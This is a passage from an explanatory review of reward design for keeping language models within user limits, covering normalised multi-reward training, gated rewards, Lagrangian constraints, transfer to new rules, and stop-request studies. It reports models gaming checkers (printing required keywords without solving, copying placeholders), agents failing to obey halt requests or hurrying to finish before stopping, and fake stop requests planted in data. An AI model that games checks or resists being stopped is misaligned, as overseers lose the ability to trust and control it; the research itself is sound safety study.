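| Attempt | Task reward | Safety reward | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
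| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe success | 10 | 0 | +0.90 | 0 |
| Safe failure | 0 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Safe success | 10 | 1 | +1.09 | +2 |
| Unsafe failure | 0 | 0 | −1.09 | −2 |

If the trainer adds the rewards before normalising them, the task reward supplies almost all of the spread in the total, so the update reinforces the unsafe success nearly as strongly as the safe one. Normalising each reward first puts them on the same scale. The unsafe success then gets an advantage of zero, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it. To discourage it, the developer has to give safety more weight than the task. With twice the weight, the unsafe success gets an advantage of −1 and the safe failure gets +1.

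Multiplying the safety reward by ten before adding the rewards would have produced the same pattern in this group. If developers normalise each reward first, they don't need to know its scale, which can differ from one prompt to the next.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how strongly each reward influences the ordinary GRPO advantage. For large groups, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

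$$\frac{\sigma_i^2+X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sum, and $X_i$ is the total covariance of reward $i$ with the others. The two rewards in the example are uncorrelated, so the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$, which is 0.995 for the task and 0.10 for safety. After separate normalisation, both correlations are 0.71.

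They tested the method, also called MO-GRPO, on translation, with separate rewards for accuracy and readability. Under ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned to score well on readability by not writing in the requested language. The table shows how often it did this when translating into Chinese. In the last column, the readability reward included a large penalty for output in another language.

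| Training | Not in Chinese (%) | Not in Chinese, with penalty (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| GRPO | 68.7 | 1.2 |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6 | 0.6 |

Without the penalty, a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's in only 33.2% of comparisons, compared with 71.7% for MO-GRPO. With the penalty, the figures were 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Normalisation helped when no reward covered the rule about language, but made little difference once a program checked that rule directly.

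A second experiment shows a possible drawback of equal weights. Ichihara and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for general quality, using a reward model that favours long answers, and for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised the quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both near their starting values, at 5.51 and 0.44. They consider this the right outcome when two important rewards conflict, but equal weights can leave a policy almost unchanged when a developer wanted some progress on the task.

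They also found that fixed scales, estimated once before training, prevented exploitation of the readability reward about as well as normalising within every group. Having sensible scales was probably what mattered in that experiment. But the fixed version needs a separate measurement pass, and its scales can become wrong when the prompts change.

### GDPO's effect on format, length and accuracy

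Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose the same remedy for a different problem. With two attempts and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives the better attempt the same advantage whether it scores higher on one reward or on both. NVIDIA's GDPO method normalises each reward within its group, adds the results and normalises the sum across the whole batch, so that the advantages don't grow as developers add rewards. An attempt that scores higher on both rewards then gets twice the advantage of one that scores higher on only one.

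Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. They ran each method five times. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy on BFCL from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains for the 3-billion-parameter model were smaller, at 1.7 and 0.6 points. Removing the division by the spread from GRPO avoids some of the problems described in earlier sections, but when they tried this, accuracy was 29.3% and none of the outputs had the correct format.

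Adding a reward can worsen performance on another objective even when the trainer normalises correctly. Liu and colleagues used GDPO to train a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, first with rewards for passing tests and for short answers, and then with a third reward for code that runs without errors. On the CodeContests benchmark, the share of programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, and the pass rate barely changed (65.8% to 65.6%). On the TACO benchmark, the share with errors fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the pass rate also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%.

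### Normalised rewards when breaking a rule pays

With equal weights, GDPO provides no signal when three attempts earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, although Liu and colleagues say it does. The two rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel after normalisation and every advantage is zero. GRPO's advantages are also all zero, because every sum is 1.

The API example has this structure. Take a group with two attempts of nine requests and two of 17. The attempts that break the limit are exactly the ones that do more work. Let $Z$ be +1 for a violating attempt and −1 for a compliant one. The normalised task reward is $Z$, the normalised violation count is also $Z$, and the combined advantage is

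$$A=(w_{\text{task}}-w_{\text{rule}})\,Z.$$

The update favours compliance whenever the rule has more weight than the task. The size of the gap, 0.292, no longer matters, so a developer doesn't need to know how much each violation gains. A penalty subtracted from the raw reward would have to exceed the gap on every task.

Removing the gap also removes information about how much the model gains by breaking a rule. If a rule is a minor preference and breaking it would double the work done, the developer may want the model to break it, or at least to ask. After normalisation, that case looks the same as one where breaking the rule gains almost nothing. Separate normalisation also does not help when every attempt in a group breaks the rule, because the violation count then does not vary.

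### Rewards that count only under a condition

A *gated reward* avoids the exchange rate by making one reward depend on another. Meta used an early version to train Llama 2, a family of open models released in 2023. One reward model scored each response for helpfulness and another for safety. The trainer used the safety score if Meta had marked the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe content, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On an unmarked prompt, a response that scored 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety received a reward of 0.10, and a higher helpfulness score would not have raised it.

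Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Staying under the limit is easier than answering correctly, and in an early experiment on a smaller model the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 updates while accuracy dropped. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to the 7-billion-parameter model, so they used a gate, giving the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, in percentages.

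| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 |

The gate improved accuracy by putting correctness first, but the model broke the length limit more often. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a three-point difference in accuracy is about one problem. The changes in length are much larger.

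To protect a constraint, a developer would reverse the gate and give the task reward only to attempts that comply. In the API task, making 17 requests would then earn zero reward, as it does under Shen's penalty of 1, but the developer would not have to choose a penalty size. When every attempt in a group breaks the rule, the gate sets all the rewards to zero, so the group has no effect on the update. Shen's penalty cancels out in that case, and the update favours the violation with the highest task reward.

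However, a strict gate can remove too much of the signal. If most attempts break at least one rule, most rewards are zero, and an attempt that nearly complied gets the same reward as one that broke every rule.

### Safe RLHF: letting training adjust the penalty

In constrained training, the developer specifies how many violations are acceptable, and the training process sets the weight of the penalty for them. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to the conflict between helpful and harmless answers. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they did not have to weigh one against the other. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm.

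The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness data train a *cost model* $C$, whose score is higher for more harmful responses. Rankings alone can't support a limit, because adding the same constant to every score would leave all the comparisons unchanged, and a cost of zero would mean nothing. Dai and colleagues therefore add the safety labels to the loss:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_w)-C(y_\ell))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_wC(y_w))+\log\sigma(s_\ell C(y_\ell))\big].$$

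Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response of the pair, and $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The second expectation pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, so zero becomes the boundary.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a limit on the average:

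$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0.$$

The number $d$ is a safety margin, and raising it makes the limit stricter. To solve the problem, they combine the reward and the constraint into one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_\theta\ \ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\big).$$

For any given $\lambda$, this is a weighted sum of helpfulness and harm. The difference is that $\lambda$, the *Lagrange multiplier*, changes during training. The trainer alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier. In its simplest form, with $\hat J_C$ as the measured average cost plus the margin and $\eta$ as a step size, the multiplier update is

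$$\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,\hat J_C).$$

The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. In the API task, a developer could set the cost to 1 for a violating attempt and 0 otherwise, and allow violations in 5% of attempts. If the policy breaks the rule in 75% of attempts and $\eta=0.1$, the multiplier rises by 0.07 per update. Starting from zero, it passes 0.292 on the fifth update, and complying then earns more reward than violating once the penalty is subtracted. When violations fall below 5%, the multiplier falls again. It should end up near 0.292 even if the developer never measured the gap.

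Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant. Before the second and third rounds, they collected new prompts from attempts to provoke harmful answers. They report that human evaluators found the trained model more helpful and less harmful, and that the adjustable multiplier balanced the two goals better than a fixed weighting. These experiments concern harmful answers in conversation, where the starting model often gave both safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, and don't test whether a model trained this way keeps to a user's limit during long agentic tasks.

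### Multipliers inside GRPO

Safe RLHF uses PPO. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same approach to GRPO, where the order of adding and normalising matters again.

Suppose the API group has two violating and two compliant attempts, and the trainer subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward of each violating attempt before normalising. At $\lambda=0.29$, a violating attempt has a reward of 0.710 and a compliant one has 0.708, and dividing by the tiny spread turns this into advantages of +1 and −1. At $\lambda=0.30$, the advantages have the same size but opposite signs, so training can swing back and forth around the limit. If the trainer instead normalises first and then weights the task by $1-\lambda$ and the rule by $\lambda$, a violating attempt has an advantage of $1-2\lambda$, which changes gradually from +0.1 at $\lambda=0.45$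 to −0.1 at $\lambda=0.55$.

When there are several constraints, adding the rewards before normalising them also makes the constraints interfere with each other. All the rewards share one divisor, which depends on every multiplier, so raising the multiplier for one constraint changes how strongly the update enforces the others. Girgis and colleagues prove this and therefore normalise each reward separately.

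They tested the method on grade-school maths with Qwen2.5 models. The reward was for short answers, and the constraints were correctness, the right format and an integer result. This reverses the usual arrangement, since a constraint protects the capability. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct and the percentage that were correctly formatted.

| Training | Correct, 1.5B | Correct, 3B | Correct, 7B | Format, 1.5B | Format, 3B | Format, 7B |
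| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with multipliers | 60.4 | 64.2 | 89.1 | 88.6 | 75.9 | 98.0 |
| GDPO | 62.9 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 95.3 | 91.1 | 99.0 |
| GRPO with multipliers, adding first | 64.0 | 75.1 | 73.1 | 93.4 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| GRPO with multipliers, normalising first | 71.2 | 80.2 | 88.7 | 95.3 | 98.7 | 98.9 |

Normalising the rewards before combining them gave more correct answers than adding them first at every model size. It also scored 3 to 12 points higher than GDPO on correctness, but its answers were longer in two of the three cases. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 127 tokens per answer when trained with GDPO and 257 when trained with multipliers. GDPO had apparently traded accuracy for brevity, which a constraint is meant to prevent.

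Girgis and colleagues compared multipliers against fixed weights and a strict gate when training a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path from images and text. The constraints included avoiding collisions and staying on the road, each with a target of 99%. The results below are for real scenes, and all the GRPO runs except the gated one normalise each reward first. The overall score is zero in any scene with a serious violation.

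| Training | Overall score | No at-fault collision (%) | Stayed on the road (%) | Progress along the route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised model only | 0.651 | 95.3 | 78.9 | 0.836 |
| GRPO, strict gate | 0.612 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 0.944 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 0.490 | 90.8 | 66.1 | 0.954 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights | 0.623 | 93.2 | 76.5 | 0.890 |
| GRPO with multipliers | 0.774 | 95.7 | 92.8 | 0.796 |
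| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 98.6 | 89.1 | 0.721 |

Reinforcement learning with the fixed weights and the strict gate all lowered the model's overall score. The model made more progress but caused more collisions. With multipliers, it stayed on the road much more often and made somewhat less progress. It still stayed on the road in only 92.8% of scenes, short of the 99% the developers had specified, which shows that setting a limit in training doesn't guarantee the policy will meet it.

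The comparison with fixed weights is also limited, because Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of weights. A wider search might have found weights that worked as well as the multipliers. Constraints may therefore achieve something that penalties can't, or they may only make a good penalty easier to find.

### Could a fixed penalty do as well?

In theory, a fixed penalty could often achieve the same result as constrained training. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) notes that strong duality holds under certain conditions, including that some policy stays strictly below the limit. The best reward within the limit then equals the best value of the Lagrangian at the right multiplier. A developer who knew that multiplier in advance could use it as a fixed penalty and get the same result, apart from ties like the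 one between the careful and reckless strategies. In practice, nobody knows the multiplier beforehand, so constrained training has the advantage of adjusting it along the way. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead proposes a fixed penalty for the same kind of problem.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, argues that penalties have a deeper flaw. SARC is a design for controlling AI agents while they run, and the paper includes a counterexample to the use of finite penalties. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky action. The risky action earns $G$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and causes a forbidden event with probability $\epsilon$. If the event carries a penalty of $M$, the risky action is worth

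$$(1-\epsilon)G-\epsilon M,$$

which is positive whenever $\epsilon<G/(G+M)$. For any finite $M$, Besanson then chooses an $\epsilon$ below this value, and the best policy under the penalised reward takes the risk.

The argument depends on the order of these choices. It fixes the penalty first and then picks an environment in which that penalty is too small. If the developer knows the environment first, any

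$$M>\frac{(1-\epsilon)G}{\epsilon}$$

makes the safe action better. With $G=1$ and $\epsilon=0.005$, a penalty of 200 is enough. It also leaves the ranking of compliant policies as it was, so it doesn't distort the original objective among them. The counterexample therefore doesn't prove Besanson's broader proposition that in some settings no finite penalty can work. It does show that no single penalty works across settings where the chance of a violation can be arbitrarily small. Besanson is careful to add that the example doesn't rule out every reward function that might represent a constraint.

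A stronger practical argument against the large penalty, at least with GRPO, is that with $\epsilon=0.005$ the update favours risky attempts on average at any value of $M$. Most groups that contain risky attempts contain no violation, and in those groups the risky attempts score higher than the safe ones. In the groups that do contain a violation, GRPO limits how far any penalty can lower an attempt's advantage.

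Rare events also slow constrained training. A limit of zero forbids the risky action in principle, but the trainer uses a finite multiplier at every step. If the policy always takes the risk and $\eta=0.1$, the multiplier rises by only 0.0005 per update on average, so it would need about 398,000 updates to reach 199, where the safe action becomes better. Besanson prefers to check each action before it runs and block the forbidden ones. In the API task, the software could refuse the tenth request. This protects the user regardless of what the model has learned, but the check must recognise the risky action beforehand.

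### Average limits and the worst attempts

A limit on average cost allows good behaviour in some attempts to offset bad behaviour in others. With Safe RLHF's cost scores, for example, if nine responses have a cost of −3 and one has a cost of +20, the average is −0.7, and the policy satisfies a limit of zero despite one very harmful answer. Scoring each attempt 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise prevents especially harmless attempts from offsetting harmful ones, because no attempt can score below 0. But the average still doesn't show where violations occur or how many rules a violating attempt broke.

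*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, August 2026) measured this effect. Its agents are small recurrent networks, not language models, and they learn to play the survival game Craftax over a billion steps. In one version of the game, killing harmless animals counts as a violation but is an easy way to get food. An agent trained only on the game's reward killed at least one harmless animal in 95% of its episodes.

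Singh and colleagues compared fixed weights and a Lagrange multiplier with a reward that applies a limit within each episode. If an episode has $v$ violations and the limit is $k$, that reward is

$$\frac{R}{1+e^{-12(k+0.5-v)}}-\rho v,$$

where $R$ is the game reward and $\rho$ is a small charge for each violation. With $k=1$, an episode with one violation keeps 99.8% of its game reward, and an episode with two keeps 0.2%. This is a gated reward with compliance as the condition. The agent also observes its running totals, since the best action depends on how much of the limit it has used.

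The table compares agents with similar average game rewards. An episode exceeds the limit if it has more than one violation.

| Training | Game reward | Episodes over the limit (%) | Violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of 1 in each episode | 34.2 | 0.4 | 1.04 |
| Average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3 | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8 | 2.20 |

The average limit worked nearly as well as the per-episode limit here. The fixed weight had a much longer tail, but its agent also earned more reward. Because killing animals earns reward, part of the difference may come from a looser trade-off. In a second version of the game, where agents had to limit how much wood they cut, the gap between the two limits was much wider. At about the same game reward, the agent with an average limit had more than one violation in 55% of episodes, compared with 10% for the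 agent with a per-episode limit. This evidence is less reliable, because one training run collapsed and the per-episode agents had little incentive to use the violations they were allowed.

When Singh and colleagues plotted average reward against average violations, fixed weights, multipliers and per-episode limits all lay on roughly the same curve. In this game, at least, an adjustable multiplier earned no more reward than a well-chosen fixed weight for the same average number of violations. The unrestricted agent earned 37.05 points. Nearly eliminating violations lowered that by 5.2 to 6.2 points, or about 16%. A limit of one violation per episode lowered it by 2.9 points, and the average limit of 0.5 lowered it by 2.7.

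Language models could have a similar problem across kinds of task. In Shen's mixed training set, only a quarter of the tasks had a restricted allowance, so a developer who limited violations to 5% of all attempts would allow the model to break the rule in 20% of the restricted ones. Giving each kind of task its own limit and multiplier would prevent this, but a limit on the average could still allow some attempts within a kind to be much worse than the typical one. Some successors to Safe RLHF change the form of the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

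## Whether compliance carries over to rules and tasks not trained on

A developer can reward or penalise a model's behaviour only on the rules and tasks in the training set, but users will give it others. An anchor's practical value therefore depends on transfer, which is how much training in one situation changes the model's behaviour in another. A later request can differ from training in four ways.

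| Change | In training | Later request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New wording or value | "Make at most nine external requests" | "Keep outside calls to five or fewer" |
| New rule of the same type | A cap on external requests | A cap on money spent |
| New task | A cap on requests during computing jobs | The same cap while booking travel |
| From chat to tools | "Answer in under 100 words" | "Don't touch this folder" during a software repair |

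A model that stored a separate entry for each prompt, like a lookup table, would transfer nothing from one prompt to another, so any transfer depends on the parameters that prompts share. The next table shows how much of each anchor is needed just to keep the model within a user's limit on the tool-using tasks in the training set.

| Anchor | Transfer needed |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining loss | All four kinds |
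| Supervised examples, summed or interleaved | None if the examples match the tasks; from chat to tools if they are refusals or short answers |
| Safety or instruction prompts | Usually a new rule, a new task and the move from chat to tools |
| Path penalty | None, if a checker recognises the violation |
| Adjustable weights and constraints | The same as the penalty or prompts they weight |

Even compliance trained with a path penalty has to carry over to new wordings, rules and tasks. Experiments often test only a small part of this. In their simplified tasks, for example, Li and Shi tested on new instances of the task types they had trained on, with the same rules.

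### New rules of a familiar type

IFEval has only 25 kinds of constraint, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. If developers write training prompts from the same 25, a high score may show only that the model has practised them. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, therefore built IFBench, a test of 300 prompts and 58 constraints that IFEval lacks. One asks for two statements to every question. Many models, some with only 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval, while most leading models of the time scored below 50% on IFBench. (NVIDIA's 82.9% in 2026 shows how quickly this changed, though by then developers could also aim their training at IFBench.)

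Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. They may be right, but they also chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so the gap between scores on the two benchmarks partly reflects difficulty. Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of unfamiliarity. They trained a model on limits of, for example, 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the tested range, even though only the number had changed. Training on a wider range that included the tested values worked about as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better. A developer who wants a model to respect any limit should therefore train it on a wide range of limits.

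Transfer between constraint categories was uneven. Leaving all letter-case or format constraints out of training barely changed IFEval scores, while leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered them the most.

The main result comes from an 8-billion-parameter version of TULU 3 trained with GRPO on IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones, none of them in IFBench. A variant added a preference model that scored each compliant response as an answer, raising its reward if the score was good and lowering it otherwise. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's chat answers to a reference model's. The scores are percentages.

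| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Verified constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| Verified constraints and preference score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | not reported | not reported |

Training on verified constraints raised the IFBench score by 19 points, so compliance can carry over to rules the model wasn't trained on. But Pyatkin and colleagues wrote the 29 training constraints to teach skills that models lacked, such as copying and counting, and IFBench tests some of the same skills. The result is evidence of transfer to new rules of a familiar type, but not to limits on an agent's actions.

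More variety in the training constraints improved transfer. So did putting up to five or six constraints in one prompt, even though IFEval and IFBench prompts have no more than three. The training method mattered less for new rules than for familiar ones. With the same model and training prompts, GRPO beat DPO by 10 points on IFEval but by only 1.3 on IFBench, which is within sampling error for 300 prompts.

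Peng and colleagues also found some transfer. Their training set covered five types of constraint, and the model improved on most of IFEval's types, including some absent from training. It improved more on the types it was trained on, and it showed no clear gain on constraints about how a response starts or ends.

In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment, capability fell mainly in chat. Mathematics and knowledge scores dropped by one to two points, but the AlpacaEval score dropped by 12. Adding the preference score recovered most of that loss but removed about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the instruction-following scores as only slightly lower, which seems inconsistent with a fall from 44.6% to 30%. The variant with the preference score also trained with fewer attempts per prompt, so the preference score may not account for the whole difference.

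### Satisfying the checker without meeting the request

One of Pyatkin and colleagues' trained models received a word problem about a flower shop's profits and an instruction to include certain keywords. It repeatedly printed the keywords without solving the problem. A program that counts keywords would give this response full marks for the keyword constraints. The behavior that carries over to new prompts may therefore be passing checks rather than doing what the user asked.

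Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, measure this with trap instructions. A trap might ask for a blog title in double angle brackets and show the word "title" in brackets as an illustration. A model that copies the illustration passes a check for brackets without writing a title. The traps look for four such shortcuts:

- copying a placeholder
- filling a list with dummy entries
- repeating a word or letter to reach a required count
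- copying section markers with nothing between them

The *hack rate* is the share of traps where the model's response shows at least one of these patterns. Guo and colleagues keep the traps out of the reward, because a model trained on them could learn to avoid those patterns and find others.

Guo and colleagues' remedy, IntentCheck, uses a second language model to judge whether a response does what the user wanted. A response earns a reward only if it passes both this check and the ordinary ones. They report that IntentCheck reduced the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. When scripts alone decided the reward, the rate reached 65.74%. Without IntentCheck, the rate was high even with a KL penalty, though they tried only a small coefficient, 0.005.

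Choosing an anchor by IFEval score alone would favor the version that cheats more on the traps. Training without IntentCheck raised the score to 90.0%, while training with it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 72.6% to 83.7%.

Guo and colleagues also tested their four trained models on FollowBench, whose constraints are more open-ended and less like those in training. The models gained 1.0 to 4.2 points, about a third to a half of their gains on IFEval. The two tests use different scales, but the results again suggest that models improve less elsewhere than on familiar, checkable rules. Average scores across 12 tests of general ability hardly changed, moving by between −0.1 and +1.1 points.

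A low hack rate shows only that a model avoids the shortcuts someone thought to look for. Testing for known shortcuts could still be useful for agents. For example, if a user allows nine requests, a test could include a tool that makes several requests in one call, so that an agent could exceed the limit while passing a check on the number of calls.

### Safe behaviour on new tasks

These experiments all change the rule but keep the same task, writing an answer. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that safe behaviour often can't carry over to new tasks as well as the ability to do them, because how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it at all.

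The API example gives some intuition. An agent that ignores limits makes 17 requests whether the user has allowed nine or 17, so a model can imitate it without reading the limit. A compliant agent has to change its plan whenever the limit changes, so a model that imitates it on a few tasks has to learn how the plan depends on the limit, as well as how to do the work.

Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple control problem. The state of a system changes according to

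$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the agent's action and $w_t$ is a disturbance. Each step costs $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$. The matrix $Q$ defines the task by setting which states are costly, and $R$ sets the cost of actions. For every task there is a best rule of the form $u_t=K(Q)x_t$. The unsafe rule, $K_{\text{unsafe}}$, minimises the expected cost. The safe rule, $K_{\text{safe}}$, minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of a given total size.

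They measure how sharply each rule changes between tasks by its Lipschitz constant, the largest possible change in $K$ per unit of change in $Q$. When the constant is large, two similar tasks may need very different behaviour, so examples from one say little about the other. Their theorem is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\ \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

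Here $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can scale the state from one step to the next, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the extreme directions of $A$, $B$ and $R$ align.

The proof needs three assumptions. The state must fade quickly. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ must be symmetric and commute with each other and with $R$, so that the problem splits into independent one-dimensional problems. In at least one of the best-aligned directions, the state must persist to some degree and disturbances must have some effect.

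If $\|B\|$, $\|R^{-1}\|$ and $\alpha$ are all 1, the fraction in the theorem is $1/(6\|A\|)$, and the first assumption requires $\|A\|$ below about 0.26. At $\|A\|=0.05$, the safe rule's constant is at least 3.3 times the unsafe rule's. At $\|A\|=0.25$, the fraction is 0.67, so the theorem no longer shows that the safe rule is harder to learn. The fraction grows without limit only as $\|A\|$ approaches zero, which also shrinks the paper's upper bound on the unsafe rule's constant, $6\|A\|$ in this example. A very large ratio therefore partly reflects an unsafe rule that barely depends on the task. In simulations, the safe rule had the larger estimated constant even when the assumptions failed or the fraction was below 1.

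In the experiments, a model is trained to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. Its error is how much its actions differ from the teacher's, and errors can be compared only within the same setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control problem | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Control problem | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Simulated drone | Safe, avoids banned areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
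| Simulated drone | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Simulated drone | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer-records agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer-records agent | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The customer-records agent is a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model, and its teacher is GPT-5.2. The safe teacher, for instance, warns the user about an invalid email address or notifies them before saving personal information. On new tasks, the error rose by 57% when the model imitated the safe teacher and by 7% when it imitated the unsafe one. This difference is much smaller than in the control problem.

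The error measures how much a model differs from a safe teacher, and some differences are harmless, so the table doesn't show how often the agent did something unsafe. The safe teacher had the safety requirements in its prompt, but the paper's description of the student's input mentions only the task, the web pages and earlier commands. If the student never saw the requirements, it had to infer them from examples, which is harder than following a limit that the user states.

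Among anchors, the results apply most directly to supervised examples. They suggest that a developer with compliant solutions to ten tasks should collect solutions to new tasks before collecting more for the same ten. Success on new attempts at those ten tasks would also be weak evidence of success on an eleventh. Slutzky and colleagues tested only imitation, and a path penalty may transfer differently. Shen's penalised model, for example, complied more often than the base model on release tasks it had never trained on.

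None of these experiments trains a model on rules for chat answers and then tests it on tool use. Safety and instruction prompts depend on this kind of transfer more than any other, but it has the least evidence.

### Requests to stop

A request to stop is a demanding test of transfer because it arrives partway through a task, often conflicts with finishing the work, and may look nothing like the limits in training. A limited search found no experiment that measures obedience to stop or pause requests with and without one of the anchors described here. The closest test of revoked permission is Shen's set of release tasks with changing vendor permissions, but the result was inconclusive.

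An experiment on a different kind of reward concerns shutdown more directly. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Cullen and colleagues trained agents to be neutral about how long an episode lasts, so that they would have no reason to resist an early end. They score neutrality by

$$-\sum_l \Pr(L=l)\log_2\Pr(L=l),$$

where $L$ is the episode's length. With two possible lengths, an agent that ends up with each half the time gets the highest score, 1 bit, whether or not anyone has asked it to stop. The score therefore doesn't measure obedience.

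*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests finished models by inserting a stop request into the record of a partly completed task. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the request's digital signature. The study tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten points in each of 150 tasks, 63,000 tests in all. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on software repair, 3.6% on command-line work and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers.

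Rates for a single model varied much more. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model, failed to stop in 0.9% of the software-repair tests but 11.7% of the command-line tests. In the developer conversations, its rate was 6.1% overall and 18.2% when the request was simply to stop now and not continue. Good behaviour on one task or wording therefore says little about another, even for the same request from the same operator. (The three settings also use different interfaces and scoring rules, so the task may not explain all of the variation.)

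The models' stated reasons suggest that pressure to finish contributes to non-compliance. In 12% to 26% of the non-compliant responses, depending on the setting, the model put the task first. When warned about its token budget, one model tried to apply its fix before the budget ran out. In the developer conversations, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

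Models also have a good reason to ignore some requests to stop, since an attacker could plant one in a file. Biyani and colleagues put 32 fake requests in data that each model read, and gave the models no way to check signatures. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped for 26 of them and Qwen for none. But Qwen failed to stop for 47.5% of genuine command-line requests when it couldn't check signatures. A test that counted only genuine requests would favour a model that stops whenever it is asked to.

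*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports that compliance also depends on the timing and placement of the request. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, always withdrew when a server told automated agents to stay out before they began. When the server told them to halt during a health check, neither GPT-4o-mini nor GPT-4o stopped in any of their 40 combined runs. Both models acknowledged the halt every time it appeared in the conversation but never when it appeared in a command's output, so noticing a request and obeying it are separate problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs on the same task.

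A developer can also enforce a stop outside the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that revoking a credential or cutting a connection works whatever the model produces. Munirathinam used a program that ended the run when it detected the halt signal, and it worked in all 120 trials. On the same task, the model stopped on its own in only 23% of runs. Anchors matter most for requests that no program recognises, such as a user asking an agent to leave the rest of a job until tomorrow.

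### What a fair comparison would need

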